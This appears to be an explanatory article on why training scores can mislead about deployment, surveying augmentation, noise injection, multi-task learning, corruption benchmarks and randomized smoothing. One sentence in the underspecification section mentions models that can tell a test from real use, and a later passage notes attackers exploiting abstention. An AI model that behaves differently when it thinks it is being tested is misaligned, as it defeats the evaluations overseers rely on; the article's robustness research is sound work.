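# Data augmentation, noise injection and multi-task learning as ways to make training performance predict deployment

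## Why a training score can mislead, and three methods meant to correct it

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Training performance is the model's score on those examples, or on examples from the same source that the developers held out for testing. Deployment is the use of the model on real inputs, which the developers did not choose. Developers treat a good training score as a forecast of good results in deployment, but the forecast often fails. Researchers have tried to improve it by adding altered copies of the training examples (data augmentation), adding random disturbance during training (noise injection), or training one model on several objectives at once (multi-task learning).

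Suppose developers train a model to read road signs from a car's camera, using photographs of German roads, and the car goes on sale in Britain. This example is adapted from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to produce evidence that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use. Suppose also that the model correctly reads 99% of the photographs it learned from, 97% of the German photographs the developers held back, and 80% of the signs that British drivers pass. The generalization gap, which is the training score minus the score on new data, is 2 points on the held-out German photographs and 19 points on British roads. The 2 points arise because the model has fitted accidental details of particular pictures. The other 17 come from distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in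 deployment. More German photographs might remove the 2 points but would do little to reduce the other 17.

The gap can also shrink because the training score falls, with no improvement in deployment. If the developers blur every training photograph so heavily that the training score drops from 99% to 84%, while the score in Britain stays at 80%, the gap falls from 19 points to 4. Augmentation and noise both make the training task harder, so anyone assessing them needs both scores as well as the difference.

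### Level, ranking and behaviour

Calling a training score representative of deployment can mean any of three things. It can mean that a model that scores 97% in training will score about 97% in use. It can mean that whichever of two models scores higher in training will also do better in use. Or it can mean that the model will keep reaching its answers in the way its developers intended. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

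Model rankings have carried over to new data better than absolute scores have, at least for image recognition. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the field's main test for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports how models performed on new test sets of freshly collected photographs. On one of these sets, the eleven models that had led the original ranking each lost between 0.5 and 0.8 of a percentage point, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. None moved more than one place. Losses are not usually that small. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that absolute error rates on ImageNet do not reliably carry over to other image tests, and that inferences about rankings have better support. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the same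 distinction in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise made as different as they could. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

Model rankings do not always carry over, though. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested models on six image datasets that were not scraped from the web, including medical images. On many of them, accuracy correlated only weakly with ImageNet accuracy. For five of the six, a model's average score on the other five datasets helped explain its result beyond what ImageNet accuracy explained. Adding ImageNet accuracy to that average improved the explanation for only two. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026)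 covers data pooled from several sources, where the mix of labels within each source changes after training. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the lowest group accuracy in training did not strongly correlate with the lowest group accuracy after the change. The size of the change was a much better predictor. For language models, Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reorder the strongest ones.

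Behaviour is the hardest of the three to infer from a score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image network, ResNet-50, fifty times, changing only the random seed. The fifty models scored almost the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not usefully predict which models would do better. The researchers found the same pattern in ten versions of a model that detects eye disease, which agreed closely on photographs from the four camera types used in training but diverged on a fifth.

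A language experiment in the same work bears more directly on behaviour. It tested models that rate how similar two sentences are. All the models' ratings correlated well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90, but the models differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

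Many different models can fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one of them. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and distinguish it from a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model is necessarily a wrong one. Their example of a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Fixing a conflict requires changing the data and may lower the training score. Underspecification can be easier to fix, because extra pressure during training can favour the intended model among those that score equally well. The same ambiguity arises with goals that earn equal reward in training, and with models that can distinguish a test from real use.

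### What each method changes

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, y for the correct answer and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average of ℓ over n examples. Data augmentation replaces each example with m altered copies:

augmented loss = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(f(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

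Each Tⱼ is an alteration, such as darkening or tilting a photograph, after which we still know the correct answer. Choosing these alterations involves assumptions about the world. For example, a "turn left" sign keeps its meaning when the photograph is darkened, but not when it is mirrored.

Noise injection averages the loss over a random disturbance ε, usually drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance s²:

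noisy loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (average over ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + ε), yᵢ))

The formula puts the noise on the inputs. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) also compares noise added to the correct answers, the network's internal values, its weights, and the updates to those weights. It counts random cropping and flipping as input noise, so the distinction between noise injection and augmentation is partly a matter of naming. No kind of noise was best on every task. A method that mixes image alterations did best in vision, randomly switching off internal units did best on text, and plain Gaussian noise worked for predicting numbers from tables.

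Multi-task learning adds the loss on another task, with a weight λ, and makes the tasks share some of the model's parameters:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

Setting λ to zero removes the extra task. Later work builds on the account in Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997). His networks compute a layer of intermediate values from the input and use it to produce every output. Training adjusts this layer using the errors on all the outputs, so a feature that develops for one task is available to the rest. The extra tasks act as an inductive bias, meaning that among the models that fit the main task, training favors those that also fit the others.

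Caruana trained a network to steer using simulated images of road, each a strip 32 pixels wide. He then added eight outputs, including the positions of the road's edges and centreline, and kept the training images the same. Steering error on test images was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained only to steer, and 27.7% lower than the average for such networks. Networks trained only to steer often did not use lane markings, which fill little of the image, whereas a network that must also locate the centreline has to represent them.

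Another experiment used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The task was to rank patients by risk of death from measurements that doctors can take before admission. The records also held 35 laboratory results, which would come too late to serve as inputs for future patients, so Caruana made them extra outputs. When the model trained on risk alone, 2.10% of the 30% of patients it ranked safest had died. When it also learned to predict the laboratory results, the figure was 1.97%. In each of his experiments, the benefit disappeared when he shuffled the extra answers among the training cases, so it had come from the information in the related tasks.

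Extra tasks can also increase errors. When Caruana gave the pneumonia network a further output, trained with a different error measure, errors fell by 10.8% among the safest tenth of patients but rose by 1.9% among the safest half, an increase that could be due to chance. He advised testing the method on each new problem. His test cases were held out from training but came from the same simulator and patient records, so these results do not show what happens under a distribution shift.

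### Noise as a smoothness penalty

For a linear model one can calculate exactly what input noise does. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. Take the squared error as the loss and add independent noise of mean zero and variance s² to each input. The error becomes

(w·x + w·ε − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

Averaging over the noise eliminates the middle term because ε has mean zero. In the last term, the products of different disturbances also average to zero, so the noise adds exactly s² times the sum of the squared weights (the squared length of the weight vector). With weights (3, 4) and s = 0.1, it adds 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25.

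The noise penalty can distinguish between models with the same ordinary training score. Suppose the two inputs come from sensors that always agreed during training. Weights (3, 4) and (10, −3) then both predict seven times the shared reading, so their scores are identical. The noise penalty is 0.25 for (3, 4) and 1.09 for (10, −3). If the first sensor later drifts by one unit, the prediction moves by 3 with weights (3, 4) and by 10 with (10, −3).

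Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a general version that covers neural networks. He expanded the network's output around each input and obtained the ordinary error plus the noise variance times an extra term, which contains first and second derivatives of the output. At the minimum the network's output is already close to the average correct answer for each input, so the part with second derivatives drops out. What is left is a penalty on steepness:

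½ s² × average over training inputs of Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Training with small noise thus has the same effect as favoring a smooth function, one whose output changes little when its input changes little. The factor of ½ appears because Bishop defined the error as half the squared difference. For a linear model, the slopes are the weights, and his penalty is half the one calculated above. The result requires small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to come near the best answer.

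Bishop's formula averages over training inputs, so noise makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the photographs the developers have, but does little for photographs unlike them. Protection against one disturbance also may not extend to another. Ferianc and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one kind of image noise outperformed people on that kind but failed on others.

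### How much a training score can guarantee

A simple inequality shows what a training score is worth when conditions change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability in deployment, and e(x) the model's error rate on x. Assume that the correct answer to a given input is the same in both places. If no input is more than C times as likely in deployment as in training, so that q(x) ≤ C·p(x) everywhere, then

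deployment error = Σ q(x)e(x) ≤ Σ C·p(x)e(x) = C × training error

The middle step works because an error rate is never negative. Training error here means the error rate over the whole training mix, which can be estimated from held-out examples.

If fog appears in 5% of the sign reader's training photographs and all of its deployment photographs, and looks the same in both, foggy inputs are 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely in deployment. C is therefore 20, and a training error of 1% allows an error of up to 20% in fog. For example, if the model misreads 100 of 10,000 training photographs, its training error is 1%. If 500 of the photographs show fog and all 100 mistakes are among them, the error in fog reaches the 20% limit. If the mistakes are spread evenly across all 10,000 photographs, the error in fog is only 1%.

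With no fog in training, no finite C exists and the bound disappears. The model might still read signs in fog well, but its training score does not guarantee it. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) states that nobody can guarantee accuracy in a new domain without further assumptions. Reweighting the training examples to match deployment does not solve this problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that reweighting methods are inapplicable when the training data do not cover the deployment data, a situation it calls typical of modern problems with many input dimensions.

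The bound also suggests how much augmentation could help. If the developers add realistic synthetic fog until it makes up 25% of the training data, C falls from 20 to 4, and a training error of 1% would then mean an error of at most 4% in fog. But fog is hard to see through, and if the harder mix raises the training error to 3%, the limit is 12%. These limits hold only if the synthetic fog is realistic, because images that no real road could produce do not raise p(x) for any image the camera will record.

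### The view from safety assurance

Ashmore and colleagues saw two difficulties for anyone who must show that a system is safe. They wrote that augmentation methods require "the identification of all possible deviations from the training data set", so the developer of the sign reader has to think of fog before adding it. Their survey separates normal operating conditions, such as a fly on the camera lens, from failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens, and from inputs an attacker has designed. They said that how to measure a dataset's coverage of normal operation was still an open problem. General-purpose methods such as noise can improve robustness without a list of deviations, but the developer then has trouble identifying what the model has become robust to.

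The other difficulty was synthetic data. Ashmore and colleagues expected evidence that artificial samples represent the real world and not some peculiarity of the simulator, and they listed supplying it as an open challenge. The challenge was still unsolved statistically in 2026, when Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin judged in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* that image and text generators had advanced faster than the understanding of when their output is reliable. In the simplest use they describe, the generator imitates the developer's own data. If the developer's photographs contain no fog, the generator has none to imitate, and the gap in coverage remains. Their review covers statistical methods, not assurance guidance, so it does not establish whether safety standards written since 2019 contain an accepted test for synthetic data.

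## Image classifiers trained on altered photographs

Researchers can estimate how an image classifier will cope with fog, snow or a shaky camera by simulating these effects on ordinary test photographs and counting the extra mistakes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of this kind. It alters ImageNet's test photographs with fifteen types of corruption, including three kinds of noise, four of blur, and simulated snow, frost and fog. Each type comes in five strengths, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph.

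Some corruptions are harder to cope with than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each model relative to AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five strengths)

If AlexNet's five error rates in fog add up to 350 and a newer model's add up to 280, the newer model's corruption error for fog is 280/350, or 80%. The mean corruption error is the average over all fifteen types of damage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, while AlexNet's score is 100% by definition. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on undamaged photographs, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the increase in error that the damage caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

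"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on its fifteen test corruptions, so that the benchmark measures performance on damage that is new to the model. It permits training with other distortions and with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

### How AugMix works

As the previous section mentioned, a network trained on one distortion can still fail on others. More variety should help, but a long chain of alterations can make the object in a photograph unrecognizable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, addressed both problems by mixing several short chains:

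1. Copy the photograph three times, and alter each copy with one to three operations picked at random, such as rotating it or reducing its range of colors.
2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original photograph in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the first three steps to make a second mixed photograph.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 60, 120 and 90 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average of the copies is 84. If the original makes up 40% of the final blend, the pixel's final brightness is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 84 = 90.4.

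The model then makes a prediction for the original and for both mixed photographs. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every possible label. Write p for the original's list, p₁ and p₂ for the other two, and y for the correct label. The loss is

AugMix loss = ℓ(p, y) + λ × JS(p, p₁, p₂)

The second term is a consistency loss, which penalizes disagreement between the three predictions. Its measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, take the average M of the three lists and then

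JS = ⅓ [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], where KL(p‖M) = Σ p log(p/M)

With two labels and predictions of (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction M is (0.7, 0.3). The three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and the divergence is their average, 0.068. It would be zero if the three predictions agreed, even on the wrong label. Only the first term of the loss uses the correct label, and only for the original photograph.

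AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on undamaged photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed noise, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast from their list of operations, so the model had not trained on ImageNet-C's own corruptions. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on a corrupted version. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains of operations reduced this to 17.0%, or 14.7% with the consistency loss added. Mixing without the consistency loss reduced it to 13.1%, and the full method reduced it to 11.2%.

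### Separating robustness from accuracy

ImageNet-C measures performance on artificial damage, which may differ from the changes that occur in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models on artificial changes and on unmodified photographs from new sources. These sources included ImageNetV2, the freshly collected test photographs from the previous section; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and frames from videos.

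Among models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the original ImageNet test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A method that makes a model more accurate in general will therefore also raise its score on the new photographs. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one. β(acc₁) is the changed-test accuracy typical of standard models with the same acc₁. They also measured relative robustness, which is the change in a model's acc₂ when the intervention is applied. They argued that a useful method should improve both.

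Suppose, as a made-up example, that altering the photographs halves a standard model's ratio of right to wrong answers. A model with 80% accuracy would drop from four right answers for each wrong one to two, or 66.7% accuracy. The table compares this model with two versions of it, one trained with augmentation and the other with adversarial training, which uses small pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes.

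| Version | Original test | Changed test | Typical for its accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | – |
| Augmentation | 84% | 74% | 72.4% | +1.6 | +7.3 |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 50% | 42.9% | +7.1 | −16.7 |

Augmentation adds 7.3 points on the changed photographs, but we would expect 5.7 of those points from the higher general accuracy. The adversarially trained version has a smaller gap between its two scores than the standard model, 10 points against 13.3, but it scores lowest on both kinds of photograph. Taori and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On one video test, which counts the worst prediction among neighboring frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

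Models' effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and had almost no correlation with that on ObjectNet (−0.01). The correlations were higher for two datasets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. On one of these, training with Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, and training with JPEG compression raised it by 6.3. Neither method consistently improved accuracy on the other natural tests.

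Results on some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted results on new datasets better than the average across corruptions did. But training on images with altered brightness did not make models substantially more robust to those datasets. A corruption that helps developers predict performance in deployment may therefore do little to improve it when added to the training data.

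### Real changes that augmentation helped with

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion that training on altered photographs does not help with natural changes. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also introduced an augmentation called DeepAugment, which passes each training photograph through a second network that reproduces or enlarges images. Random changes to that network's weights and internal values, such as setting some to zero or reversing their sign, distort its output.

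A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of the renditions. DeepAugment reduced the error on renditions to 57.8%, and DeepAugment with AugMix reduced it to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8%. Speckle noise reduced the error on renditions only to 62.1%. Taori and colleagues also analyzed ImageNet-R and found that the combined method's improvement remained after the correction for accuracy, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

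Hendrycks and colleagues also gathered 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked performance on these photographs. They also questioned ImageNetV2 as a test, citing an estimate that the usual accuracy loss of 11 to 14% would fall to 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in the dataset's construction. If that estimate is right, a method's failure to help on ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence against the method.

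In another test on their own data, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, and tested them on shopfronts in France. Error rates roughly doubled, and no augmentation helped much. They suggested that existing augmentations mainly reduce a network's reliance on texture, or are not varied enough to imitate differences in architecture. Similarly, training on blurred German signs might help the sign reader from the previous section read blurred British signs, but it would not teach it to read a sign that Germany does not use.

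The two teams' results are compatible because the effect of augmentation depended on what changed at deployment. Augmentation helped when texture or fine image detail changed but did little for new places and new designs, a difference that a single robustness score would hide.

### Overlap between training and test

Testing a model on artificially corrupted images is less informative if the model has already trained on the same types of corruption. When Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on selected ImageNet-C corruptions, the networks mostly became robust only to those corruptions. A high score on them would have been weak evidence of robustness to others.

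Some studies still test models on the same kinds of changes used in training. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared seven training methods on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images. Four of the methods used contrast changes in training, and the researchers tested all seven on contrast changes. This design can show that a model handles a change its developers anticipated, which is useful if hospitals' images differ in contrast, but not how the model would handle an unfamiliar scanner. The paper cites a review of 516 studies of medical-image AI, fewer than 6% of which included any external validation.

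AugMix removes operations identical to the test corruptions, but operations that merely resemble them remain a problem. Mintun and colleagues argued in 2021 that augmentations help most on corruptions similar to them, and they built a second set of corruptions that differ from the standard ones. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on both sets. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, AugMix raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the standard corruptions but by only 3.0 on the dissimilar ones. Combining Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice two training photographs, raised it by 5.7 and 7.1 points respectively. The choice of corruptions clearly affected which method looked best, though resemblance may not be the whole reason, since the two sets can differ in other ways.

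In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) dealt with overlap by training a second model. The task was to spot faulty products on a production line, such as a box with a missing part. They measured the chance that a detector gives a faulty product a higher anomaly score than a good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. At test time, they randomly left each photograph unchanged, darkened it or shrank the scene within the frame.

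The researchers' full training recipe, which included changes of brightness and scale, scored 94.9% on unaltered photographs and 94.1% on the mixture. Those scores could have come from a robust method or from training on the kinds of changes used in the test, so the researchers also trained a version without those two augmentations. It scored 93.2% and 92.5%. The augmentations had therefore added about 1.7 points to both scores, and the model lost less than a point on the mixture with or without them.

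Two of the strongest existing detectors fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3% on the same mixture. A third, which had scored 89.2% on unaltered photographs, did better than both, with 73.9%. These detectors judge a product at least partly by how far its photograph is from photographs of good products, and Efe and Temizel suspect that darkness alone increases that distance. The second detector averaged 85.6% when they scored each altered condition separately, and fell to 62.3% only when they mixed the conditions. It could still rank products photographed in the same light, but no single cutoff worked for all lighting conditions. A factory could fix this by setting a separate cutoff for each one.

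Both changes in this experiment were artificial, and the second model still trained with blur and noise, which may have helped. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

### Altered samples that stay near the originals

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a theory of why some augmentations help models handle changes that the augmentations do not imitate. The theory requires that an augmentation sometimes produce images very close to the original, so that training keeps the loss low throughout a small region around each photograph. They prove that, under their assumptions, the loss then also stays low when the model's weights change slightly, which is called a flat minimum. Their argument resembles Bishop's result that small input noise favors smooth functions, but it covers augmentations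 in general.

One upper bound on the error after a distribution shift is the sum of the error on the augmented training data, a term for the model's complexity, and half the divergence between the original training distribution and the new one. Augmentation can reduce the complexity term but doesn't change the divergence, so the bound is not very informative when deployment is very different from training.

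Yoo and Yoon compared five augmentation methods. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, AugMix often produced images close to the originals, and it reduced the error on corrupted photographs from 59.1% to 42.6%. DeepAugment produced almost no such images and increased the error from 59.1% to 62.3%. On the larger ImageNet photographs, DeepAugment produced images close to the originals and reduced the error from 69.4% to 56.7%.

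Other results in the same experiments fit the theory less well. PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training photographs, produced few nearby images on CIFAR-100 but had the lowest error, 35.1%. AugMix produced slightly more nearby images than DeepAugment on ImageNet but barely changed the error. A method that changes the style of images produced no nearby images but gained 3.9 points on a test that moves between photographs, paintings and sketches. Nearness may therefore contribute to robustness, but it does not predict which augmentation will work best.

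### Synthetic training images

Developers can also generate new training photographs instead of altering old ones. Siedel and colleagues added as many as a million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and gave some of them the colors and textures of paintings. The painted versions scored worse on a standard measure of realism but were better for training, perhaps because the unrealistic textures of generated images matter less once painted textures replace them. On TinyImageNet, combining this method with random image alterations raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 24.7% to 49.3%.

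Generated images alone raised accuracy on undamaged photographs by 11.4 points on TinyImageNet but by only 1.2 on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the TinyImageNet generator was trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which TinyImageNet derives, so its images could add information that the smaller training set lacked. The CIFAR-10 generator was trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

Siedel and colleagues also warn about how developers choose settings such as the share of generated images. Developers usually hold back part of the training data for validation, try several settings and keep the one that scores best on the held-back part. But the generator had learned from all the training photographs, including those held back, so its images resembled the validation photographs. This inflated the validation score and made a high share of generated images look better than it was. They conclude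 that benchmarks such as CIFAR need separate validation data. Developers would need to set the validation photographs aside before anyone trains the generator.

Efe and Temizel had an image generator edit photographs of good products so that they appeared faulty, and used the edited images for both training and validation. The validation score reached 100% early in training, so they could no longer use it to tell better models from worse ones. The finished model scored 94.9% on test photographs of real faulty products. This result provided the evidence that Ashmore and colleagues had asked for in 2019, that training on artificial samples had taught the model something about the world.

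### Severity and the scale of training data

Generated photographs can also be used to test classifiers. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons to an image generator that let them gradually adjust the strength of a change, such as from light to heavy snow in the same scene. They produced 14 kinds of change at five strengths and tested more than 40 classifiers.

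The ranking of models depended on how strongly the photographs were altered. When Dünkel and colleagues gave photographs a painted look, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) did better than its competitors at mild settings and worse at strong ones. An average over all strengths, such as ImageNet-C's corruption error, hides this. The researchers also recorded the first setting at which each classifier got a photograph wrong. Failures increased gradually with snow but clustered around one setting for the cartoon style. A developer who knows how much snow to expect can use a curve of these failures, but would get little help from a single average.

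Image generators used to build tests can change more than the intended feature, and some of their images no longer show the right object. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such images, but human viewers found that about 1% remained. The team also trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images, and it gained more than 10% on ImageNet-R. But they had modeled eight of their 14 changes on ImageNet-R's styles, so this is another case of overlap between training and test styles, even though the test images were real.

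Developers can collect so much data that fewer conditions are new, instead of imitating new conditions. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that only training on more data helped across several natural changes, though not reliably. Networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on new datasets, but the figure was −0.2 for one trained on 300 million photographs from a Google collection. The best such model reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

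On ImageNet-R, the gain from extra data reached 29.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude. Pretraining on a collection about ten times the size of ImageNet, but without Instagram's pictures, reduced the error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. So the amount of data seems to have mattered less than whether it included the kind of picture in the test, as the coverage bound in the previous section would suggest.

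The training method can also make up for a smaller collection of photographs. Dünkel and colleagues scored vision transformers of the same size by how much accuracy they lost relative to AlexNet, so lower scores are better. Ordinary training on ImageNet gave a score of 0.93, and training first on the larger labeled collection gave 0.72. Three methods that train first on ImageNet's photographs without the labels gave 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. These collections hold millions of photographs, not billions, so the comparison does not show how much web-scale data would improve a model trained this way.

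## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee obtained from added noise

Randomized smoothing guarantees, for each input, that no disturbance below a calculated size can change the model's answer. This includes inputs that arrive after deployment. Training on altered photographs can raise a model's average score on damaged images, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) presented the standard version of randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improving on two weaker guarantees. They wanted to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to cause mistakes. They sought a proof that covers every attack up to a given size because stronger attacks had broken many earlier defences.

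### From noisy votes to a radius

The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added, keeping the correct labels.
2. At deployment, make many copies of each input, add fresh noise of the same strength to each copy, and classify them all.
3. Return the class that receives the most votes.
4. Use the votes to calculate a radius within which that answer cannot change.

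Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the top class, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Then

radius = (s/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹(p), gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Suppose s is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a road sign "stop" and 10% "give way". The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

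The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by about 8 levels out of 255 each.

The guarantee works because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change. If the input moves by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share changes by at most d/s. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, points out that this limit depends on the noise level but not on the classifier. In the example, the top class starts 2.56 ahead of the runner-up on this scale. Its value can fall by at most 2d while the runner-up's rises by at most 2d, so the lead cannot disappear until 4d reaches 2.56, at d = 0.64. Unlike Bishop's smoothness penalty, which acts only around the training inputs,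 this limit holds at every input, as long as the deployed system keeps voting over noisy copies.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. For any disturbance beyond that radius, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. A particular classifier may be much more stable than its certified radius indicates. They constructed one whose smoothed answer never changes, although the formula gives it a radius close to zero.

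### Confidence bounds and abstention

No one can calculate a neural network's exact vote probabilities, so they have to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. A lucky sample would make the radius too large, so Cohen and colleagues use a small first sample to guess the top class and a larger second sample to calculate a lower bound on its probability. The bound has a 99.9% chance of being correct. They assume that the runner-up has all the remaining probability.

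If 90 of 100 copies in the second sample are labelled "stop", the lower bound is about 0.775 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies are, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Each certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius.

If the lower bound is one half or less, the certification procedure abstains. A second procedure, which needs less compute and returns an answer without a radius, abstains when the lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. On ImageNet, this second procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. It was right on 65% of images and wrong on 23% with 100 copies, and right on 69% and wrong on 30% with 10,000. Most of the extra answers were therefore wrong, and abstaining had lowered accuracy only slightly.

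However, an attacker can exploit abstention. A disturbance slightly smaller than the radius can make the vote so close that the procedure requiring less computation often abstains. The true majority answer stays the same, but a car that receives no answer still needs a safe fallback.

### The price of a wider radius

The formula holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy inputs. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, contains 150,528 values. Noise with s = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example. Ordinary photographs almost never look like the result, so a classifier trained only on clean images has no training examples like the noisy copies. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that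 certified accuracy drops sharply when the classifier is trained without noise.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as a chosen value. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and 100,000 noisy copies of each:

| Noise level s | No disturbance | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
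|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sample size. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81 × s, which is 0.95 at the lowest noise level.

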